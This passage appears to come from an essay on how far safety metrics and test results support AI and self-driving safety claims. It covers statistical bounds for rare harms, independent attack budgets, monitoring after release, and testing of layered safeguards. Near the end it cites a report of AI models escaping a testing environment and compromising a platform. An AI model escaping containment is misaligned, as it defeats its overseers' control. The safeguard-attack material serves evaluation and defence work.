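Passing this check is weak evidence, because the systems with and without safeguards usually differ so much. A metric that falls from 98% to 12% when the developer removes the safeguards may still fail to distinguish two well-protected models. To learn whether the metric tracks harm, the developer would need to compare systems with different records of harm, such as car models with different crash rates.

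### Repeated and reworded items

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that score.

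For one question that a model answered correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, on four.

The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right about 60% of the time (0.969^16). They did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. When failures on a safety metric cluster like this, most users never see one, but anyone who finds a prompt that causes a failure can reuse it.

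Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly. These results don't measure safety, but a developer could apply the same method to harmful requests.

An average can be stable even when individual results are not. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), agents' overall scores hardly changed between runs (correlations of at least 0.98), but only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs. The overall scores are stable enough for ranking agents, but not for a claim about how an agent will handle a particular request.

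Rereading the items is an easy way to check the count. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left after checking that people could answer the originals. They then removed 115 for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

### Independent attackers with a stated budget

A developer's own testers may stop too early, as the re-tests of published defences showed. Independent attackers have less reason to stop early, but their failure means little unless readers know how hard they tried. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting results for that number.

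Suppose a team makes 100 attempts to get past a filter and fails every time. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, the team would fail all 100 times only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). The test therefore rules out success rates of 3% or more with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 2%. At that rate, a user who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To claim that such a user will probably fail, the team needs to test many more attempts than the user would make. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, although a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

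### Whole-system trials

Trials of the whole system, such as the laboratory trial of language models and the simulation of a car with different detectors, check whether a better score leads to a better outcome. Comparing scores with each other cannot show this. These trials cost more because they need people, equipment or a realistic simulation.

Simulated users make such trials cheaper, but someone has to check them against real users. Caban describes a study that made this comparison for an AI customer-service agent, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. They made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, and the errors were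 larger for speakers of African American English. A developer who relies on simulated conversations should repeat some of them with people from each group that will use the product.

### Comparison with recorded harm

The most direct test compares a metric with harm that has already happened. Just measuring that harm takes a lot of work. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

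Companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore had to decide which crashes a typical driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with automated driving, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200, so the reduction was 68%. If the researchers had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, the reduction would be 36%.

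IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company released enough mileage data. With a rate for only one company, nobody can check whether companies with better detector scores have lower crash rates. Publishing miles driven would take the other companies little effort and make that test possible.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

For rare harms, the number of trials becomes the main obstacle. If each trial independently causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

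$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

The system also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

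Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Its table shows how many test miles are needed to compare a fleet with human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
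| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release. Fleets have grown since then. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But the 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies during the test and that the cars and their surroundings don't change.

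It also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer's three million trials are really 30,000 prompts, each reworded 100 times. If all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30,000 trials, and the upper bound is one in 10,000, which is 100 times weaker. For partial correlation, a common rough correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

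where *m* is the number of versions and ρ the correlation between them. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within families for the top 12 models. With ρ = 0.2, three million trials are worth about 144,000, and the bound is about one in 48,000. Statisticians designed the correction for averages, so it is only a guide when there are no failures at all.

### Combining trials with earlier evidence

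Developers usually know something about a system before they test it in use. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to combine that knowledge with test miles. An assessor states a confidence θ that the true death rate per mile is no higher than an ambitious target ε, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. After *n* miles without a death, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is no higher than the human rate *p* is

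$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

In one example, the target is a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

In terms of odds, the confident assessor starts at 9 to 1 and has to reach 19 to 1, so the miles only have to roughly double the odds. The doubtful assessor starts at 1 to 9, so the miles have to multiply the odds by 171.

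The result therefore depends mostly on the starting confidence, which needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify, together with the record of similar systems. A developer's general optimism wouldn't count. The method also requires many more miles than the standard calculation once people die in the test. With 43 deaths, supporting a death rate 20% below the human one takes 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the standard calculation.

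### Checks after release

Before release, the developer should write down how many failures it expects, so that it can compare the prediction with what happens. Suppose it predicts 50 unsafe answers in a random sample of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers find 80. If the prediction were right, a count that high would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such samples, so the developer should re-examine the claim. It should also investigate a count of 5, because reviewers may be missing failures.

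Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so developers often use a filter to choose conversations for review. They also need to sample the conversations it doesn't flag. If a filter flagged 10,000 of a million conversations, for example, reviewing only those would miss any failures in the other 990,000.

| | Conversations | Read by reviewers | Unsafe answers found | Estimated total |
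|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 198 |

A developer that read only flagged conversations would miss about a sixth of the failures. The second estimate is rough, since two failures are compatible with a total from about 24 to 715.

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, but a raw count depends on both how safe the system is and how much people use it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving cars in the United States had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Miles driven rose by a factor of 3.3 over the same period, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. The mileage is partly extrapolated, but each mile can become safer even as incidents affect more people.

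For most AI products, the incident reports are also poor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that each incident database uses its own criteria. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends on what the news covers. A database that lists few incidents for a product is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe.

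### Events that reopen the claim

The safety performance indicators in a safety case cover gradual changes in known quantities. Before release, the developer should also list the events after which it will reassess the claim, whatever the indicators show.

| Event | Premise in doubt | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All of this still holds after changes | Repeat the tests, and justify any old results it keeps |
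| New users, language or country | The test resembles use | Sample their use and test with people from the new group |
| Almost every current system passes the test | The metric reflects the property named | Introduce a harder test and run both for a time |
| New attack | The test resembles use | Try it on the live system, with variations |
| Far more or fewer failures than predicted | Any of the five | Find out whether the system, its use or the reporting changed |

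Evidence from an old version can still count toward a new one. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version drove, because the assessor's strong starting confidence applied only to the old version.

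Saturation is common enough to plan for. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. The share was still 43% among benchmarks less than two years old, so choosing a recent test offers little protection.

### Current guidance

Official guidance covers running tests better than it covers what the results justify. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks for language models, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asks evaluators to define their objective before choosing a benchmark, then covers running the test and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on the reliability of AI agents. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a later NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, also starts from an organisation's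 objectives before turning to what to measure.

The UK AI Security Institute and NIST's AI centre both belong to an international network of government testing bodies. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, so it gives developers little help in deciding whether a score supports a safety claim.

Rao and colleagues set out six categories for monitoring after release, including security, human factors and whether the system still works as intended. They report that validated methods and common terms are only beginning to appear. NIST is also running two test programmes. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one that tests models on data their developers have not seen, which should make scores harder to inflate. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches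 ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes the other, which combines expert ratings with feedback from human testers.

### When the harm must never happen

Critics can object that none of these methods work for the worst harms, such as engineered pandemics. If a harm has never happened, there is no record to compare with the metric, and waiting for it to happen would validate the metric too late to prevent the harm.

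The objection is right about direct validation. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of whether developers might become unable to predict or steer an AI system. They found that none had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous abilities, and that monitoring after release may not help in the most severe cases because people might not detect the incident or be able to recover from it.

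Indirect evidence can still support narrower claims. Near misses are more common than disasters, and a single near miss can refute a claim. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. If those reports are accurate, nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to reject the claim that the environment would contain those models.

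Turning near misses into a probability of disaster is much harder. Suppose a developer records five near misses a year. If one in 100 would end in disaster, the annual risk is about 5%, but if it is one in 10,000, the risk is 0.05%. Nobody can measure that ratio before the first disaster. Trends can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on a fall in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars. Drivers may intervene less simply because they have come to trust the car.

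Testing for intermediate outcomes, which lie on the path to the harm, takes fewer trials. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, demonstrating that a fleet matches the human injury rate takes about a seventieth of the miles needed to do the same for deaths. But fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, for the same reasons that any surrogate can fail. A laboratory task can stand in for one stage of a biological attack, but the claim then covers only that stage.

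Developers can also test the mechanisms that are supposed to prevent the harm. Suppose a dangerous request must get past three barriers, such as a refusal, a filter and a human reviewer. If each barrier is tested 300 times without failing, a developer can put its failure rate below about 1%. If the barriers also fail independently, the chance that all three fail is below about one in a million. Showing this takes 900 trials, instead of the three million needed to test the barriers together.

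The saving depends on the barriers failing independently. If one request in 1,000 is written well enough to get past all three, the true risk is at least one in 1,000, and testing each barrier separately would probably miss it. Testers should therefore attack all the barriers together, and engineers should look for shared weaknesses, such as a filter built on the same model it is supposed to check.

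Even together, these tests don't support a precise claim such as "the annual risk of catastrophe is below one in a million", because it also covers routes to harm that nobody has thought of. A developer can support a narrower claim that a single success would refute, for example that serious attempts failed to get the model through a step that every known route requires.

Uuk and colleagues warn that limits on what evidence can feasibly be gathered do not show that a dangerous ability is absent. They want regulators to expect different evidence for different types of risk, so that regulators don't dismiss a severe risk because it is hard to study. That difficulty also doesn't justify a developer's claim that its system is safe.
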